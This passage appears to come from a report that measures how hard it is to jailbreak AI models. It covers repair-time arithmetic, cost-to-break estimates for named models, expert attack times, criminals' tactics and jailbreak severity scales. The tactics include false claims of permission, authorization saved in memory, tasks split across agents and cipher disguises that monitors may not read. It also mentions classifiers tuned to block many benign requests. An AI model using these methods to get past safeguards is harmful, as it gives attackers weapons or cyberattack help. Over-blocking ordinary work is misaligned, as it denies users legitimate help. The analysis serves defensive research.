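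Wang and colleagues also tested attacks from outside the contest. The average success rate of five of these fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but almost all of the improvement came from one attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, although accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75% to 68%.

The study gives little evidence about disguises like those in this report. Its one cipher attack had a 0% success rate before the contest began, so training could not lower it. The attacker's new strategies mostly reframed requests, for instance as technical or hypothetical questions.

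### Harm before the first detection

Repair cannot undo what happened before anyone noticed the jailbreak. Suppose a later review catches each successful use with probability *d*, that successful uses continue at a rate of *r* per day, and that a repair takes *T* days. If the detections are independent, the average number of successful uses before the repair is

1/*d* + *r* × *T*

If each use of a jailbreak has a 2% chance of being detected, attackers use it 20 times a day, and repairing the filter takes three days, the expected total is 110 uses, with 50 up to detection and 60 during the repair. Repairing the filter in one day would prevent 40 of these uses, and doubling the chance of detection would prevent 25.

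Whether 110 is tolerable depends on how much harm one answer can do. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, and warn against relying on it alone when a single answer can cause great harm. In the earlier example of a 50-step weapons project, a person who needed one answer per step would have a 36% chance of getting all of them unnoticed if *d* were 2%, and a 0.5% chance if *d* were 10%.

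A company is more likely to discover a jailbreak early if honest people find the same jailbreaks as criminals, which is one reason to pay for reports. Attackers may also reveal a method by trying it on mild requests before dangerous ones. After a report, the company still has to build, test and install the repair. It cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

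These calculations assume that each use gives a separate chance of detection. Peng and colleagues likewise assume that a slower review can recognize harmful answers after the model has sent them. This assumption fails if the reviewer cannot read the cipher, because the reviewer may then miss all 50 answers for the same reason the filter did. The review should therefore work differently from the filter, for example by using a stronger model with more time to decode the text, or a person who can ask why an account keeps sending unreadable messages.

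## Evidence from deployed models and real attackers

Outsiders cannot inspect the safeguards around most commercial models, but anyone can pay to send prompts to the models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used this access to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. Government testers have also published how long their experts needed to find jailbreaks, and security researchers have recovered prompts that criminals used.

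### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were openly harmful. The other half asked for technical details with hardly any innocent use, and two outside experts rated each of these. Running all 1,500 jailbreak variants on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them separately for each model and domain:

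1. They tried each variant on eight requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests and called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

This threshold is stricter than it appears because the automated graders missed nearly a quarter of real successes. At that rate, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count. However, grading errors probably do not explain the strongest models' good results. Human labellers checked 200 random attempts on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after a second review.

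Timm and colleagues measured cost in two ways. The simpler way divides the money spent on a random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The other imagines an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, gives each a quick screen, tests the survivors thoroughly and stops at the first that works:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

Suppose each attempt costs $0.05. The screen takes 8 attempts, and the full test takes 103, including those 8. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak, the expected cost of finding one is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44.

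The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. For example, it would be 2 if ten successful jailbreaks amounted to only five distinct ones. This adjustment is debatable because an attacker drawing at random from the same pool finds near-duplicates as easily as distinct jailbreaks. It makes more sense as an allowance for attackers who start with a different pool.

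### Two models held and two broke

The researchers assembled 1,000 of the variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The table counts variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
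| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

These averages imply a budget of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok and $5,000 for the one on Gemini. For the attacker who stops at the first success, the estimates are higher:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
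| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), said that both models broke for under $300 and that breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain, cost $24. The $300 claim holds for the simple average, but every estimate for Gemini in the second table is above $300. The statement also describes a $58 attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this, because neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

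The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound for cases in which the search found nothing. It assumes that about 0.3% of candidates work, the upper limit after 1,000 failures. The same bound applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains and to Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the limits of the search and cannot be used to rank the models that passed. FAR.AI compares this bound with the $58 average to claim a more than hundredfold spread. By the second method, the gap is at least 69-fold in the four domains where Grok broke, and at least 24-fold for Gemini.

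About 77% of the expert's variants were universal for Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the two sets tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had improved attacks on known weak points but had not found new ones. A random search may therefore be a good guide to what a skilled person can do with the same building blocks, but it gives much less information about building blocks it doesn't include.

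The leaderboard also leaves out the effect on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many probably benign requests, with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Some of Fable 5's robustness may come from this caution. Anthropic also loosened its biology safeguards in August, after FAR.AI's test, so the July result may not describe the system people used later.

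### A minimum standard and newer models

FAR.AI turned its test into a benchmark for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks, alone or combined, can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Other companies already know how to stop these attacks, so passing shows only that a model meets a minimum standard.

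Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters that can read common encodings and monitors that check the model's reasoning and activations. Monitoring the reasoning is useful because it may be in plain language even when the answer is encoded. They note that the two companies whose models resisted the attacks had each spent more than a year improving layered defences.

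The standard covers only static attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive ones because running them for every variant and request would have been too expensive. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work where static attacks stop making progress, so the models that passed were not tested against the attacks most likely to break them.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appeared. Other organizations have tested some of them. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest on its own leaderboard. This makes it less likely that FAR.AI's ranking depended on its choice of prompts.

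Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes two models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons got past Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries on Astra or 12 on Neon. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. These rates are for single breaks, so they are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

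On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that addresses overcaution in models. It combines harmful requests, some using common jailbreak techniques, with harmless requests that a model should answer.

A model's ranking can change when the attacker persists. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. In conversations, the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. For one version of Grok, turning reasoning on lowered the success rate in conversations by 45 percentage points. Customers often cannot tell whether a service has turned on a setting like this, and a leaderboard result may be for a different setting from the one they use.

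### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with leading companies to attack their systems before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse questions in both. Finding it took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

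The two times measure different kinds of work. For the first system, the expert found and used a publicly known weakness. The second system resisted known methods, so the expert had to develop a new one. The second time is therefore fairly direct evidence about attacks a developer has not anticipated, and it shows that one skilled person could invent such an attack in about a working day. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

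The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems, which the institute chose but does not name, and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is not a general rate of improvement. The institute found much less progress in some other companies' systems and in most other subjects. The comparison also predates the automated red-teaming that now competes with the best human attackers, so hours of expert time may soon be a poor measure of difficulty.

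The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI found none in two newer models, but that does not show that they have none. Its researchers used fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, while the institute's experts could keep inventing new attacks until one worked.

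More capable models were not better protected either. In data from a public competition, differences in scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute also mentions the risk that a model can interpret a language or encoding that its monitor cannot, but reports no measurements of this risk.

### What criminals typed

Criminals may use whatever method is convenient, unlike red-teamers, who choose methods that might get past strong safeguards. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, has analyzed prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on users' computers. It found no sophisticated encoding, and users who met resistance usually replied with some version of "I'm allowed to do this."

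Some users claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or described an attack as a hacking contest or authorized research. Others saved a general statement of permission in the model's memory so it would apply to every later session. Several split a project into small tasks. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided their attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, gave each a narrow job, and described the jobs in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign of refusals in that operation, which compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

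This is a working example of the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. It is also a kind of disguise, although the text is readable and contains nothing to decode.

Safeguards sometimes worked. Models refused to test one company's systems without proof of authorization and declined a request in Portuguese to write a fake staff form for stealing passwords. In another case, a model repeatedly resisted a man building a tool to overload websites, but only after writing the basic program. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. One attacker who met refusals switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

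Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The cases support this for the people it studied, but they do not provide a success rate. If the model firmly refused someone's first request, the log would be short and show no malicious results, so researchers might never notice it. Talos also could not always tell whether a user was a criminal or a legitimate tester.

The absence of encodings in the logs could mean that attackers rarely use them, that they do not need them, or that the attackers who use them leave no logs. The logs record what the user typed, so base64 would have been easy to see. Selection bias is a bigger problem than missed encodings. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the material online by accident, and someone careful enough to devise a private cipher might also be careful enough to delete the log.

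The best-supported explanation is that these attackers did not need encodings. A false claim of permission is especially effective in cybersecurity, because security testers and criminals ask for much the same work and the model cannot check who owns a computer. Encoding the request would have added effort and might have made the model's code worse. The logs also contain prompts in Turkish, Chinese, Spanish and other languages, but the attackers were apparently writing in their own languages, not trying to disguise their requests.

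Attackers might still turn to ciphers if plain claims stopped working. A claim to own a laboratory is less persuasive when the request is for a biological weapon, and ciphers and encodings were among the successful methods in Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons. Better safeguards may lead some attackers to disguise their requests and others to switch to an unprotected model. The Talos logs include someone who switched, but one case is little evidence of which response would be more common.

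### A disputed jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for approved users. Within days, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards using several AI agents. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company replied that the published examples did not prove a real jailbreak. The two sides could disagree about whether the outputs amounted to a jailbreak even if they agreed on what the model had written.

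Both models soon went offline because of a similar disagreement. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

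Anthropic and government representatives then met to resolve the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not let people use the model without its safeguards.

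Anthropic then tested how much the bypass helped an attacker. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocked more ordinary programming requests too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. These test results come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, though it says Amazon and the government helped review the evidence.

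### Scoring severity

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began to draft a common scale so that a company and a government could discuss the next jailbreak in the same terms. The draft that Anthropic published in July rates a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond other available tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on.
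- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one before. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

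Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have rated as serious at the time. The same jailbreak would now rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if the model's safeguards have not improved.

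The effort has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reports that the forum has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The system grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

Such scales help a company decide what to repair first, but they are a poor measure of robustness to unknown attacks, because someone has to find a jailbreak before anyone can score it. Under Anthropic's draft, a new cipher that took months of specialist work to develop would also score low for discoverability, even though existing filters might miss it.

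Severity is even harder to judge when the finder keeps the method secret. A universal jailbreak announced in July 2026 without its method remains only a claim until the developer or an independent tester reproduces it on a range of harmful requests. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that statement predates the announcement and so neither confirms nor refutes it. FAR.AI's July test cannot refute it either, because the test may not have included the withheld method among the combinations it tried. Finders have good reasons to withhold a dangerous prompt, but they can still let a trusted tester confirm the result privately.

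### Cost compared with pass or fail

Every system that the UK institute attacked failed a strict pass-or-fail test. That result matters to anyone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't distinguish a system that broke in 10 minutes from one that took most of a day. Measuring the effort each attack required shows this difference. It also helps a company judge whether an improvement was worth the expense, and whether a particular kind of attacker would have the resources to continue.

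The dollar estimate can mislead, however, because FAR.AI's calculation includes what the developer charges for each attempt. Halving a model's price would halve the estimated cost of breaking it, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The estimate also leaves out the labour of building FAR.AI's software, which it assumes the attacker already has. The number of attempts is therefore often a better guide than the dollar figure. If fewer than 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker would have to screen more than 330 on average, at eight harmful requests each. Sending over 2,600 harmful requests in one domain would give the developer many chances to notice the account.

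For unanticipated disguises, the relevant effort is that of inventing a method, which a search through known building blocks does not measure. The institute's 7 hours comes closer, because the expert had to go beyond public techniques. But that figure may apply only to the first attacker, because once someone publishes a working method, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer repairs the weakness.

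Some developers do not fix known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain tested. The model's weights are public, so an attacker can also run it without the developer's filters. Making Claude or GPT hard to break therefore protects the public only against attackers who need something they can't get from a model that is easier to break.
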